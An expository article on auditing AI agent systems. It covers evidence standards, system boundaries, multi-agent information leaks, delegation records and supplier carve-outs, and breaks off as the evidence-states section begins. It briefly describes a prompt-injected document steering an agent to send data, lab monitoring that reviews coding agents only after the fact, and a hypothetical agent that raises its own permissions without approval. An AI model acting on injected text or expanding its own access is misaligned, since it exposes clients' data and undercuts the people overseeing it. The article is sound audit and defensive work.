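# Auditing AI agent systems: boundary reviews, audit evidence and independent verification

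## What an audit of an AI agent system is

An audit of an AI agent system checks an operator's claims about the system against a written standard and against records of what the system did. An AI agent is an AI model that carries out tasks by calling tools that act on other systems, for example to open files, send messages or make payments. Operators make claims about their agents to customers, insurers and regulators, who usually cannot check them directly. Much of the method for auditing agents comes from financial auditing, where auditors have long had to test statements about events they did not witness. Not all of that method transfers, because an agent often writes the only record of its own work, while a company's sales also appear in the records of its customers and its bank.

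### A firm and its document agents

A hypothetical firm runs three agents, all using a model supplied by an outside vendor. A coordinating agent takes requests from staff and delegates work to a reading agent, which goes through a client's folder, and an emailing agent, which sends documents. The firm also runs two pieces of ordinary software, an authorization server that issues permissions and a mail gateway that delivers every email leaving the firm. The firm tells its clients that "a person approves every external email". *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao et al., 2026) contains the original version of this example, which has a single document agent and fictional records, and was written without running an agent.

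Suppose an employee asks for a summary of the client's folder to go to an outside lawyer. A model on its own only produces text. The program that runs the agent, called the harness, finds the tool requests in that text and passes them on. Each request, or tool call, consists of a tool's name and its arguments, which for an email include the recipient's address and the attachment. The coordinating agent calls the reading agent, which calls a file tool for each document in turn and returns a summary. The emailing agent then calls the send tool. The harness adds an entry for each call to a log, a running record of events. The reading agent also works in a sandbox, an isolated environment that in this firm contains the client's folder and has no network connection. If a document contains a hidden instruction to forward the folder to a stranger, the reading agent cannot directly obey it.

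The system is designed so that an employee signs in and approves the email at the authorization server before it goes out. The server records a grant, which is a permission that names the recipient and the attachment. The gateway then delivers the message and records the delivery in its own log. The clients have only the firm's word that every email last month followed these steps.

### The parts of an audit

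Accountants call this kind of check an assurance engagement. ISAE 3000 is the international standard for engagements on anything other than past financial information, and APESB's *Extract of Standard on Assurance Engagements ASAE 3000* (2014) gives the definition adopted in Australia. A practitioner aims to obtain enough suitable evidence to express a conclusion. That conclusion should make the intended users more confident in the result of evaluating some subject matter against criteria.

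In the terms of ICAEW's *Three-party relationship*, a guide from the chartered accountants' institute for England and Wales, the firm is the responsible party because it performs the operations that others rely on. The practitioner is the auditor, and the users are the clients whose documents are in the folders, and perhaps the firm's insurer. The criteria have to be a written policy on what counts as approval, because the statement alone does not specify whether one approval can cover ten emails, or whether a click in the agent's chat window is enough. The evidence consists mainly of the logs from the harness, the authorization server and the gateway. The conclusion is the auditor's finding about the emails from a fixed period.

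ICAEW's *The five elements* treats it as essential that the responsible party acknowledge its responsibilities. Agent systems make that awkward. The firm can blame the vendor's model, and the vendor can blame the way the firm connected it to the mail system, so the auditor needs one party to answer for the emails before any work starts. At least one intended user must also be someone other than the responsible party. If the firm's engineers go through the logs for their own management and nobody else reads the result, they may have done useful work, but it is not an assurance engagement. (Self-declarations and certificates are different things again.)

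Before accepting the job, a practitioner also has to ask whether the criteria are suitable and whether the necessary evidence is obtainable. Zhao and colleagues adapt these preconditions to agents and let the auditor find a claim supported, contradicted or undecidable. They borrow only the structure of an assurance engagement and leave out materiality (how large an error must be before it matters), sampling and the auditor's independence, so a verdict under their scheme is not a professional assurance opinion.

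### Accountability, auditability and auditing

An auditor can do little with a system that leaves no usable evidence, so *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between accountability, auditability and auditing. Accountability is the goal, and it means that an auditor can determine whether the system complied with policy and who was responsible for a violation. Auditability is a property of the system, which must produce, preserve and expose enough trustworthy evidence to make that possible. Auditing is the activity of reconstructing the system's behaviour, checking it against the policy and assigning responsibility.

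Their main claim is that no agent system can be accountable without auditability, which is close to true by definition when the words are defined this way. The five conditions that they argue a system must meet before an audit can reach a defensible verdict are more substantive. The table lists failures that apply these conditions to the document agents.

| Condition | The auditor's question | A failure in the example |
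|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | What happened? | The log shows a call to the send tool but omits the recipient |
| Lifecycle coverage | In what context? | The log shows an approved email but not the earlier draft that a policy check blocked |
| Policy checkability | Did the action comply? | The log has no field for approvals |
| Responsibility attribution | Who was responsible? | The log names the emailing agent but not the coordinating agent that gave it the task |
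| Evidence integrity | Is the evidence trustworthy? | IT staff can edit an old entry and leave no sign of it |

A large log can fail on any of these. Nian and colleagues prove that if a policy requires a certain field and no relevant entry contains it, compliance cannot be decided from the log, however many other events it holds. They admit that this is not a deep result, but it means that whoever chooses a log's fields also decides, probably without noticing, which questions an auditor can later answer.

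It is less clear how far current systems fall short. Nian and colleagues count 617 security findings in six open-source agent projects and treat them as a sign of poor auditability. But insecure code can still be auditable, and the findings came from their own scanner. They also acknowledge that they have not yet fully audited any deployed system.

Auditability has meanwhile entered international guidance. The 2026 Singapore Consensus on AI safety research came out of a meeting in May and has more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, including staff of AI developers and government safety institutes. In its companion report on agents, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) make auditability one of ten principles. Authorised parties must be able to reconstruct and verify an agent's decisions and actions, during a run and after it. Developers should build logging that captures inputs,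 tool calls with their parameters, outputs and reasoning traces, including the plans that the agent rejected. Deployers should protect the logs against tampering and use them for alerts. Where several agents work together, the operator of the orchestration layer has to keep the audit trails coherent. In the example, the firm has this duty because it runs the coordinating agent.

Bengio and colleagues find that regulators are moving towards the same baseline. Article 12 of the EU AI Act, for example, requires high-risk systems to allow the automatic recording of events. But the guidance under the principle calls for records only from the developer and the deployer, and protection against tampering does not help if an entry was never written. Zhao and colleagues object that Article 12 requires logs without naming the records that would settle a particular claim. The Australian government's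 AI technical standard covers the people involved more fully. Its *Statement 4* suggests recording who modified a system, under what authority and why, and lists auditor independence among the measures for "end-to-end auditability".

### Monitoring, evaluation and incident response

Monitoring helps the operator while the agent runs. A dashboard may show that the emailing agent is unusually busy, and a guard may block a suspicious call, but neither necessarily produces records an auditor can use. A dashboard that records prompts and tool names may suit the operations team even if it omits the approvals and callers an auditor needs. Nian and colleagues argue that even a good guard does not replace later audits, because a blocked action still needs an explanation and an allowed action still needs a trace. They suggest writing these records at the point where the guard intercepts calls. In their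 own test, such a guard blocked all 48 attacks in a curated set and gave false alarms on 1.2% of 500 harmless calls, with a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds. The test shows that recording at this point adds little delay. It is weaker evidence about blocking, because real attackers are not limited to the attacks in a curated set.

Capability evaluation measures what an agent can do, or tends to do, under test. Bengio and colleagues put it under a separate principle, validated deployment, in which outside evaluators test an agent in realistic conditions and the deployer decides how much autonomy to allow. A good result might show the firm's clients that the emailing agent rarely skips the approval step, but it can't show whether a particular email in March had an approval. An audit should also examine the system's configuration, but Zhao and colleagues point out that a configuration can show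 what an agent could do, while only the record of a run shows what it did.

Incident response starts from a known or suspected harm, such as a client's documents reaching a journalist, and responders first try to stop the damage. They will want the same logs as an auditor, but an audit can begin without an incident, and the auditor may find that all the emails examined complied.

### Sufficient and appropriate evidence

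*AS 1105*, the audit evidence standard of the board that oversees audits of US public companies (PCAOB), requires evidence to be sufficient and appropriate. Sufficiency refers to the quantity of evidence and appropriateness to its quality, meaning its relevance to the claim and its reliability. Auditors need more evidence when the risk is higher and less corroboration when the evidence is better. Collecting more of the same poor evidence does not make up for its quality, so ten thousand entries from the emailing agent's log still count as one source.

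The reliability of evidence depends on where it comes from and how it reaches the auditor. In general, the PCAOB ranks evidence from a knowledgeable source outside the company above evidence from internal sources alone, because an outside source usually has less to gain from a favourable result. It also ranks evidence that the auditor obtains directly above evidence that arrives indirectly, because each intermediary might change or omit something.

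How far an auditor can rely on the gateway's delivery log depends on who runs the gateway and how the log reaches the auditor. If the firm runs the gateway and its IT staff export the log, Zhao and colleagues count it as an independent record, on the assumption that the agent and the team behind it cannot alter it. Under the PCAOB's standard, the log is still information produced by the company, so an auditor would have to test its accuracy and completeness, or the controls over them. If an outside provider runs the gateway and the firm forwards the provider's file, a newer paragraph of the standard applies, effective for audits of fiscal years beginning on or after 15 December 2025 (PCAOB, 2025). The auditor must then understand where the file came from and how the company handled it, and must either test the file for modifications or test the controls over that handling. A file sent straight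 from the provider would be better evidence. These rules bind auditors of financial statements and apply to agents only by analogy, but they show that "independent" is ambiguous, because a record can be independent of the agent but not of the firm.

The PCAOB also warns that asking the company's staff does not, by itself, provide enough evidence that a control works. It adds that watching a procedure shows only how people perform it at that moment, and that they may perform it differently because someone is watching. For a similar reason, Bengio and colleagues want evaluations of AI models that still work when a model can detect that it is being tested.

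The international counterpart to the American standard, ISA 500, is under revision. The IAASB (2026), the board that issues it, published a draft on 5 August 2026 that redefines audit evidence and tightens the requirements for judging relevance and reliability. Comments are open until 15 December, and the IAASB's *Summary Work Plan for 2024-2027* (2026) targets the fourth quarter of 2027 for the final text.

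Accounting distinguishes occurrence, which means that the events in the record really happened, from completeness, which means that every event that belongs in the record is there. To test occurrence, the auditor takes an email from the agent's log and looks for its delivery at the gateway. To test completeness, the auditor takes a delivery at the gateway and looks for it in the agent's log. Suppose the log lists forty emails and the gateway has a delivery for each. The log passes the occurrence test, but a forty-first email could still have gone out unlogged. The firm's statement is about *every* external email, so it depends on completeness.

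### What changes with agents

These ideas are already familiar to anyone who audits payroll programs. But a payroll program runs much the same steps every month, so an auditor can learn a good deal about the next run by testing one. An agent chooses its steps according to the task and what it finds along the way. Given two requests for a summary, the reading agent may open different files in a different order, and the coordinating agent may retry a failed step in a different way.

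It also does this between human reviews. The employee in the example sees the request and, if all goes well, the approval screen. No person carries out the steps in between, so nobody can explain them later. Nirupam Samanta, a security practitioner writing for ISACA, an association of IT auditors, describes a hypothetical agent that raises its own permissions for half an hour to finish a job. The auditor finds no ticket and no human approval, only the log line "Permission temporarily elevated to complete task." The example shows that a record can be accurate and still contain no authorization.

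Samanta concludes that auditors must now establish why an action occurred as well as who performed it, and wants logs to capture the agent's intent and the alternatives it rejected. The Singapore principle is much the same. Such records may help an auditor decide where to look, but their weakness as evidence is that they are the agent's own account of itself. In this they are like a manager's answer to an auditor's question, which the PCAOB does not accept on its own.

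When a company pays a supplier, the bank and the supplier each have a record that an auditor can compare with the company's books. An agent's log has no such counterpart by default, as Zhao and colleagues observe. The firm's emails are easier to check because they pass through a gateway, and each should have a grant at the authorization server. If the firm also claimed that the reading agent opened only the files it needed, the auditor would have only the harness's log to go on, unless the file server kept its own access log.

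## Boundaries: what is inside the system and what each part may do

A system's boundary determines which components belong to it. An auditor who wants a file server's access log, for example, first has to know whether the server is part of the audited system. But people who build and review agents also use "boundary" for a single agent's permissions, the points where one agent passes work to another, and the sandbox around an agent. A firm can have good evidence about one of these boundaries and none about the others.

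### Four senses of boundary

The scope boundary sets what the audit covers. In the example, it might include the three agents, the harness, the authorization server and the mail gateway, and exclude the vendor's model and the file server. An authority boundary limits what one component may do. The reading agent may read the client's folder, and the emailing agent may send a message that has a grant. A handoff boundary limits which data or instructions may pass between components, such as the summary the reading agent sends through the coordinating agent to the emailing agent. The containment boundary limits what the system can reach, whatever its agents try to do. The firm's containment is the reading agent's sandbox and a network that lets mail out only through the gateway.

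Any of these can hold while another fails.

| Event | What holds | What fails |
|---|---|---|
| The reading agent copies a hidden instruction from a document into its summary, and the emailing agent acts on it | Containment: the reading agent never touches the network | Handoff: text from a document arrives as if it were an order from staff |
| The sandbox lets the reading agent change files, and it overwrites a contract | Containment: nothing leaves the sandbox | Authority: the agent may only read |
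| A fault gives the sandbox a network connection, which the reading agent never uses | Authority: the agent reads only the client's folder | Containment: the agent could have sent the folder anywhere |
| An invoicing script that the audit does not cover emails clients without approval | Authority: every audited agent stays within its permissions | Scope: the firm's claim is about every external email |

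Containment does little to establish how a system uses data. Chung and Badhe (2026) make this point in *Local Is Not a Sufficient Privacy Boundary* about AI features that run on a user's own device. Local processing determines only where the computation happens. A meeting assistant that never contacts a server can still combine someone's calendar, email and drafts, and put an inferred fact into a message.

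They also have useful rules for drawing the scope. Before any testing, the evaluator lists the data sources, stores, tools and routes that the feature uses. If the feature can reach a path that the audit leaves to someone else, the evaluator records that path as "adjacent". If an adjacent path matters to the result, the evaluator can't draw a conclusion about the whole workflow until somebody has examined it. Marking a path "not applicable" requires evidence that it doesn't exist. If nobody at the firm knows whether the agents can post to the office chat, the chat is undetermined, not out of scope. Without this step, a test may find no leaks only because the testers never tried the route that leaks.

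Chung and Badhe, who both work at Google, applied the method to four features from Apple, Google and Microsoft, using public documentation. The documents gave evidence of only coarse limits on data access, and in all four cases they did not establish how the features controlled the workflow as a whole. Chung and Badhe did not test the features themselves, so these findings apply only to the documentation.

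### The inventory

An audit needs a list of components before it can check any limits on them. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), an insurer with its own standard for agents, provides one in *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, its response to a Financial Stability Board consultation. The paper distinguishes an AI agent from the agentic system in which it operates, which includes its prompts, tools, permissions, memory, other agents and human overseers. AIUC argues that assessing the model alone cannot establish whether the configured system is under control. AIUC has a commercial interest in more assessment, but the example supports its argument, because the example firm's three agents all use the same model and only one can send email.

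The table adapts AIUC's list to the document agents and adds the programs that write the logs.

| Component | Question to ask | Where to cross-check the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Model and version | Which version answered each call? | The vendor's usage or billing records |
| Prompts | What standing instructions did each agent have on the date in question? | The prompt's change history, compared with a request that the harness actually sent |
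| Tool definitions | What can each tool do, and with which arguments? | The permissions that the mail or file system gives to the tool's account |
| Credentials | Which accounts and keys can each agent use, and until when? | The authorization server's list of live permissions, and the accounts that appear in the gateway's log |
| Memory | What does an agent keep between tasks, and who can write to it? | The stored contents and the storage system's access log |
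| Sub-agents | Which agents can start or instruct other agents? | The identities registered at the authorization server |
| Guardrails | What does each filter block, and who wrote its rules? | The filter's configuration and its record of blocked calls |
| Approval points | Which actions need a person, and what does that person see? | Grants matched with deliveries, and a copy of the approval screen |
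| Outside services | Which companies receive data from the system? | Contracts, invoices and the firewall's record of outgoing connections |
| Log writers | Which program writes each log, and who can edit or delete entries? | The list of administrators on the log's server, and a second log of the same events |

It is easy to confuse a prompt with a permission. If the emailing agent's prompt tells it never to send without approval, but its account at the gateway can send anything, then the firm has asked for a limit and hasn't set one. The account decides what the agent can do. This is why most of the cross-checks are at the system where an action takes effect, rather than in the agent's own configuration. (Whether a limit really stops a forbidden action is a matter for testing.)

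The inventory also needs a completeness test, because the firm's engineers will list only the components they remember. The auditor can find missing components, such as the invoicing script, by taking every account that sent mail through the gateway last month, or every outside address the firewall recorded, and checking that each matches an entry in the inventory.

### When every component keeps its limit

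Suppose the client's folder contains a memo about a company the client plans to buy. The firm's policy allows only people working on a deal to receive information about it. The outside lawyer is handling an office lease.

An employee asks for a summary of the folder to go to the lawyer. The reading agent may read confidential files, so it reads the memo with the other files and writes a summary that includes one sentence about the purchase. It has no network connection and sends nothing outside. The coordinating agent passes the summary on, which is its job. The emailing agent requests approval from the employee, who sees the lawyer's address and an attachment called "Folder summary" and approves. The authorization server records a grant, the gateway matches it to the message, and the lawyer learns about the purchase.

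An auditor who checked these components one at a time would find nothing wrong. Even the firm's public claim that a person approves every external email is true in this case. The policy concerns a path from a confidential file to an outside address, but the firm had implemented it only as rules for individual components.

Wu and Gong (2026), in *Beyond Single-Agent Alignment*, call this a context-fragmented violation. Each action passes a check against what the acting agent knows, but the sequence fails a check against everything the organisation knows. In their example, Titan is the codename of a secret project, and only the research department's records contain that fact. The department's agent logs a bug fix in the "Titan module", which is fine inside the department. A marketing agent told to keep customers informed then puts the fix into a customer email.

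They prove that no check limited to one agent's own information can reliably catch such a violation. The proof pairs a sequence that breaks the policy with a harmless one that looks identical to the agent. A local check has to give both the same answer, so it gets one of them wrong. This follows almost directly from the definition, but it means that an audit can't find the problem with the lawyer's email by testing the emailing agent alone, however thoroughly, because the missing fact is in the client's folder.

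Labels on documents help less than one might expect, because a summary can lose them. Wu and Gong give the example of "Fixed critical bug in Project Titan authentication", which after two rounds of paraphrase becomes "Improved login security". A filter that looks for the word Titan will pass it. They propose attaching restrictions to the sources of a text instead of its wording, so that an output made from two sources inherits the restrictions of both:

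$$\pi(\tau_1, \tau_2) = \tau_1 \cup \tau_2$$

Here $\tau_1$ and $\tau_2$ are the sets of restrictions on the sources, and $\pi$ gives the set attached to the result. The rule can block more than necessary, because a summary of forty files inherits the strictest restriction on any of them, even if the summary contains nothing from that file. It also works only for restrictions that somebody has entered in a system, and Wu and Gong acknowledge that it misses those that people know but haven't written down, or that appear only in loose documents.

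They built a benchmark of 200 scenarios, 160 of them violations, and scored detectors by F1, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of violations caught. Their system scored 0.95, a prompt-based filter 0.85, and a conventional rule-based filter 0.65. But with four violations for every harmless case, a detector that flags every message would score about 0.89. Even the prompt-based filter did worse than that, and their own system's lead is smaller than it looks. They also ran eight commercial models in workflows with several agents and found violation rates between 14% and 98%, with higher rates when data crossed from one department to another. The range is so wide, and the tests are of their own design, so the results can't be used to estimate the rate at any real firm, but they do suggest that firms shouldn't count on a model to notice the problem unaided.

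The same thing can happen gradually, with no single confidential sentence. *Information-Theoretic Privacy Control for Sequential Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) treats the case in which every agent has a privacy budget. If agent $i$ knows a secret $S_i$ and produces an output $O_i$, the budget requires

$$I(O_i; S_i) \le \epsilon_i$$

where $I$ is mutual information, a measure of how much the output reduces uncertainty about the secret. The paper shows that a chain of agents can leak far more than these limits suggest, even when each agent stays within its own. An ordinary case would be three outputs that mention a company's industry, its city and the size of a deal. Each rules out little, but together they may identify the company. *Agents That Know Too Much* (2026), a survey of privacy in agents, considers composition the harm most specific to agents and the one that controls on single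 steps address least.

In conventional software, tests of the parts and a limited set of interactions can support a claim about the whole. Agents decide at run time which tools and other agents to involve, so the set of interactions has no such limit. In *Beyond Component Testing*, Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues (2026) classified 262 papers on validating agents and related systems. They want evidence from complete runs.

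An auditor also has to look inside the system for these failures. Reading the sent emails would reveal the sentence in the lawyer's summary, but not a confidential passage that the reading agent had left in a memory shared with agents working for other clients. *AgentLeak* (2026), a benchmark of 1,000 scenarios, therefore monitors seven channels, including the messages between agents and their shared memory, and finds that privacy risk is often in internal channels that an audit of outputs alone misses. Each extra agent adds to this risk. *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel* (2026) points out that a new agent is one more party that data can reach, and that whether the data is sensitive is a separate question from whether that party may have it.

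Free text is a particularly poor medium for handoffs between agents. The receiving agent can't tell what the sender meant to include from what the sender should have removed, according to *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), and a fixed format reduces leaks but doesn't prevent them. The firm could require the reading agent's harness to attach a list of source files to each summary. The gateway could then refuse an external email that draws on a restricted file unless the grant names that file. This would give the firm the rule it lacks about how restricted material may reach an external email, and the employee would see the memo's title on the approval screen.

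### Controls without owners

Nobody at the firm had the job of writing that rule. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) looked for similar gaps on a larger scale, in AI companies' use of coding agents on their own software. One of the four authors is at the University of Oxford, one is at SaferAI, and two are independent. They used three hazard analysis methods designed for systems in which accidents can arise from interactions between parts that all work as intended. They had no inside access, so they modelled a generic developer using published safety frameworks, other company documents and legislation.

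One method checks whether a described control structure is complete. The public documents are fairly detailed about technical controls such as sandboxes and monitoring, and much thinner on who is in charge of them. Carlucci and colleagues found four control actions with no named person or team to carry them out:

- keeping the access policy up to date
- assessing catastrophic risk and writing the quarterly summaries
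- pausing, restricting or rerouting a model
- reporting incidents

The risk assessments and summaries correspond to legal duties under SB 53, a California law on frontier AI developers. Four other controls had a named enforcer but no named author for the policy behind them: access control, the list of permitted commands, automated tests of security settings, and sandboxing. One named role could expand a model's deployment before an audit, but no role had the stated authority to scale it back.

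These are gaps in the public record, and the companies may well have internal owners for all of these jobs. But an outside auditor can't hold owners accountable if they aren't named.

Another method is to look for ways a control could be unsafe even if it exists. For example, an order to shut down an agent may come too late because the warning sat in a queue or approval took too long. Anthropic's and OpenAI's monitoring has this weakness, since both companies describe reviewing their coding agents' sessions after they finish. According to OpenAI's figures, reported in Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab's own code*, the company's monitoring covers about 99.9% of internal coding traffic, with review arriving about 30 minutes later. Even with that coverage, a review this late cannot stop a change that goes into the codebase within ten minutes.

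The remaining method examines what happens when everything works and people behave normally. Reviewers who see an agent's explanation alongside its code tend to confirm the explanation instead of judging the code independently. Code written by agents accumulates and becomes the standard for judging later code. Teams adopt a new model while the monitoring is still set up for the old one. They also accumulate exceptions to permissions and remove alarms that rarely go off. Because these adjustments all respond to the same pressures, several safeguards meant to back each other up can weaken together.

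Carlucci and colleagues haven't confirmed that any of this is happening. Their method for studying everyday work calls for direct observation, but they had only descriptions of how the work is supposed to be done. They used language models to suggest some of the scenarios. They decline to rank the hazards by likelihood and accept that other analysts might have produced a different list. I would treat the results as questions for an auditor to ask, and they are easy to apply to the firm. Who wrote the gateway's rules? Who can withdraw the emailing agent's permission on a Saturday? Does the employee who approves an email read the attachment, or only the agent's description of it?

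### Following a request through delegation

Even if every rule has an owner, somebody still has to work out who initiated a particular email. Kühlewind and Birkholz (2026) propose a way to do this in *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions*. The document is a draft from September 2026, submitted by individuals to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards. It has no formal standing.

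In one example, a user asks an agent to book a cheap flight. The agent contacts a booking agency's agent, which contacts an airline's agent, and the user ends up with a business-class ticket that can't be cancelled. Any of the three agents could be at fault, and without linked records the user can't tell which one should pay for the mistake.

Under the proposal, each participant records its own part. There are four types of record:

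- Interaction records hold prompts, approvals and refusals, as well as conversations between agents.
- Delegation records show who passed authority to whom, with what scope and constraints.
- Authorization transition records show each change in permissions, such as an approval or an expiry.
- Action records describe what happened at the system where an action took effect.

Every record carries a trace identifier, shared across the whole request, and a parent identifier, which points to the event that led to it. For the lawyer's email, an auditor would start with the action record at the gateway and follow the parent identifiers back. They should lead to the coordinating agent's delegation to the emailing agent, and then to the employee's original request. The employee's approval should appear as an authorization transition with the same trace identifier and an earlier time than the delivery.

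The draft's sample records are only meant to illustrate the format, but they share a trace identifier, so an auditor could practice reading them as one run. At 10:00 an agent creates a calendar entry, using a permission to write to the calendar. At 10:01 it gives a sub-agent permission to send email until 10:30. At 10:02 the user approves extending the calendar permission from reading to writing. In a real audit this order would be a finding, because the agent created the entry two minutes before the approval. The samples also don't show where the agent got the right to send email, and the sub-agent's permission doesn't name a recipient. An auditor would make the same comparisons on real records.

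It can become unclear who was responsible at several points along such a chain. If the firm's three agents share one account, the gateway can't distinguish between them. Nian and colleagues point out that a log may omit both the delegating agent and the fact that the system chose a connecting tool during the run. The trail may also stop between two companies if the second company's systems drop the trace identifier. To protect the privacy of those who took part, Kühlewind and Birkholz suggest hiding the earlier part of a chain behind an opaque identifier when it crosses between organisations, but the auditor then needs someone's cooperation to see the hidden part. A delegation record can also be accurate about permissions even if the word "cheap" was dropped from the request along the way.

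The draft acknowledges that it can't help if a service refuses to record what happened, or if all the operators collude. It also wouldn't show who was at fault in the case of the lawyer's email, because a complete chain would show valid authority at every step from the employee to the gateway. The fault lies with whoever should have written the missing rule, and the only place the auditor might find that person is an inventory with named owners.

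### Suppliers outside the audit

Every step of the firm's work also sends text to the model vendor, whose systems the firm's auditor may have no right to examine. Accountants have established ways of handling such suppliers in System and Organization Controls (SOC) reports, in which an independent accountant reports on the controls of a company that provides services to others. A SOC 2 report can cover security, confidentiality and privacy, among other things. A supplier to the service company is called a subservice organisation.

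The AUASB, Australia's auditing and assurance standards board, defines two methods for handling a supplier's controls in an audit of a service company. The inclusive method covers the supplier's relevant controls in both the system description and the audit. The carve-out method describes what the supplier does but excludes its controls from both. The audit still covers the service company's own monitoring of the supplier, which may consist of reading the supplier's audit report. The AUASB wrote these definitions for controls that affect financial reporting, but SOC 2 reports on security use the same two methods.

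AICPA (2022), the American accountants' institute, explains that management chooses between the two methods. That choice may be limited, because the inclusive method depends on the supplier's cooperation, as the audit firm Schellman also notes. A small firm is unlikely to persuade a large model vendor to cooperate.

METR's *2025 SOC 2 Type 1 Report* (2025) is an example of a carve-out. It covers the platform on which METR, a non-profit, evaluates the capabilities of AI models. The platform runs largely on Amazon Web Services (AWS), whose services the auditor did not examine. The auditor concluded that METR's controls were suitably designed, provided that AWS applied the controls that METR's design assumes. METR reviews AWS's audit reports at least once a year. Developer sandboxes are also outside the scope. A Type 1 report assesses only the design of controls on one date, so it doesn't establish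 that they worked.

AWS is the only subservice organisation in the auditor's statement of scope. OpenAI appears in a list of software, described as an "AI tool". This isn't irregular, but the entry doesn't show what METR sends to OpenAI or which of OpenAI's controls METR relies on. If the firm's SOC report listed the document agents' vendor in the same way, clients would learn very little about the company that processes the text of their documents.

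A Type 2 report, which tests whether controls worked over a period, can have the same gaps. Windsor Group AG (2026), a Swiss company that moves marketing data between platforms, has one covering three months of 2026. Its auditor excluded the cloud host and did not evaluate the controls that Windsor's customers are supposed to operate, so the opinion depends on assumptions about both the host and the customers. In the example, the firm is a customer of the model vendor, so the vendor's report may assume that the firm protects its access keys and sets the right options, and someone has to check that it does.

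If the firm carves out its model vendor, its auditor will not have examined which model version answered, how long the vendor keeps the text, which vendor staff can read it, or which other companies the vendor passes it to. The firm can ask for the vendor's own SOC report and check that it covers the right service and months, though that report may have carve-outs of its own. Even the inclusive method would leave a gap, because examining the vendor's security controls does not test whether the model will follow a hidden instruction in a document.

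AICPA sets a stricter rule for a different type of engagement, the examination of a whole company's cybersecurity risk management. It holds management responsible for all the controls in the programme, including those a third party performs, and requires the description to cover them. This is closer to what the firm's clients would want, since they gave their documents to the firm and did not choose its vendor.

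How much a carve-out matters depends on the claim being audited. To check whether a person approved every external email, an auditor can compare the authorization server's grants with the gateway's deliveries, a check that depends little on the vendor's controls. But an audit that carved out those controls could not support a claim that nobody outside the firm could read a client's documents without permission, because that claim depends heavily on them.

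## Turning a statement about an agent into a claim that can be checked

Two careful auditors could read the same logs and disagree about whether "a person approves every external email". They might define approval differently, look at different months, or differ on whether a missing log entry counts against the firm. Zhao and colleagues want the firm and its auditor to settle these questions before anyone reads the logs.

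### The definition and the three verdicts

Under their definition, a claim about an agent is auditable when it specifies four things:

- the policy and its version
- the actions and the period that the claim covers
- the records that the check requires, which the auditor must be able to obtain, and who writes each of them
- the decision rule, which fixes in advance what evidence leads to which verdict

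Under the rule, a claim that every action in scope meets a policy gets one of three verdicts. The claim is *contradicted* when the required records establish that an authenticated action in scope violated the policy. An action is authenticated if the evidence shows that the agent took it. If the violation is an absence, such as a missing grant, the log that should contain the grant must be complete for the relevant period, because otherwise the firm may have issued the grant and lost the entry. The claim is *supported* when evidence of coverage shows that the records captured every action in scope, and each of those actions complied. Otherwise it is *undecidable*, and the auditor has to name the missing record.

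An undecidable claim may still be true. The verdict means the evidence fits both a month in which every email complied and a month in which one didn't. A claim that meets all four parts of the definition can still become undecidable if the firm later loses a log.

### Rewriting the firm's statement

The rewriting starts with the policy, because the statement doesn't define approval. Zhao and colleagues use the third version of an invented policy, P-7. Under this policy, a grant from the authorization server must cover each email that leaves the firm with an attachment. The grant must specify the recipient and the attachment's hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the file changes. A signed-in person must approve the grant before the email is sent. One grant may list several documents for the same recipient, so a person can approve them as a batch.

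The next step is to fix the actions and the period: emails with attachments that the agent sent to external addresses between 1 and 31 March 2026. (The original example has a single document agent. In the firm with three agents, this is the emailing agent.)

The claim then needs its records and their writers.

| Record | Writer | Who gives it to the auditor | What it should show |
|---|---|---|---|
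| Agent log | The agent's harness | The operator | What the agent tried to send, and under which grant |
| Grant log | The authorization server | The identity team | Who approved which recipient and attachment, and when |
| Delivery log | The mail gateway | The IT department | What left the firm, with a hash that the gateway computed itself |

The last step is to apply the three verdicts to these records. The gateway's log is the evidence of coverage if it is complete for March, and the grant log should contain every approval. The finished claim is that all the agent's external emails with attachments in March complied with version 3 of P-7.

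The new claim is narrower than the statement the clients heard. It leaves out emails without attachments, so it wouldn't cover an agent that pasted a contract into the body of a message. It also leaves out the invoicing script, which isn't one of the agents. The new claim could therefore be true even if the original statement was false. For this reason, the worksheet from Zhao and colleagues keeps the original wording above the rewritten claim.

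The worksheet also has a field for what can't be determined even when every record is present. In this case, that includes what the employee understood when approving and who is legally responsible. *An Evidence Model for Agentic Processes* (Brömme, 2026) sets similar limits in its general vocabulary for evidence. For example, a signature on a record doesn't establish that anyone authorized the recorded action.

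### A confirmation and a grant

P-7 requires a grant because of a distinction in *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, by Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026). The paper was an individual draft at the IETF until a working group adopted it and replaced it with its own version, which Zhao and colleagues use. The draft applies existing standards to agents, mainly OAuth, which lets one program act for a person at another program without having the person's password.

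When a person delegates authority under OAuth, the agent sends them to the authorization server, usually in a web browser, where they sign in and approve the requested access. The server returns a code to the agent, which proves its own identity and exchanges the code for an access token. The agent then presents the token to the system it needs to use, such as the gateway. The authorization server has a record of who approved the request, and the agent had no part in writing it.

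An agent can also obtain a token on its own behalf, with no person involved. P-7 excludes these grants. Without the exclusion, an auditor could find a valid token for every email and wrongly conclude that a person had approved each email.

For a confirmation, by contrast, the harness pauses, asks the employee whether to send the email, and logs the click. Kasselman and colleagues state that such interactions "do not by themselves constitute authorization", and that the agent must bind them to a grant from the server. The program that displays the button also writes the record of the click, so the record is only as reliable as that program. One way to bind a confirmation to a grant is for the server to send a request to an authenticator app on the employee's phone. Kasselman and colleagues concede in their draft that the protocol for this doesn't fit well when an agent needs approval in the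 middle of a task.

An auditor should also check what a grant allows. Kasselman and colleagues note that access tokens typically work for many transactions, so a grant might permit the agent to send any email that afternoon. Such a grant could be valid under OAuth but wouldn't meet P-7.

Zhao and colleagues argue that requiring a separate approval for every email may encourage people to approve without thinking, though they cite no measurements for this. They also argue that a batch with a defined scope can still be checked. With either kind of approval, the grant doesn't establish that anyone read the attachment.

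### Five states of the evidence

Zhao and colleagues examine the March claim under five states of evidence. They constructed the records for teaching, so the case illustrates the rule but is not evidence of how often real agents behave this way.

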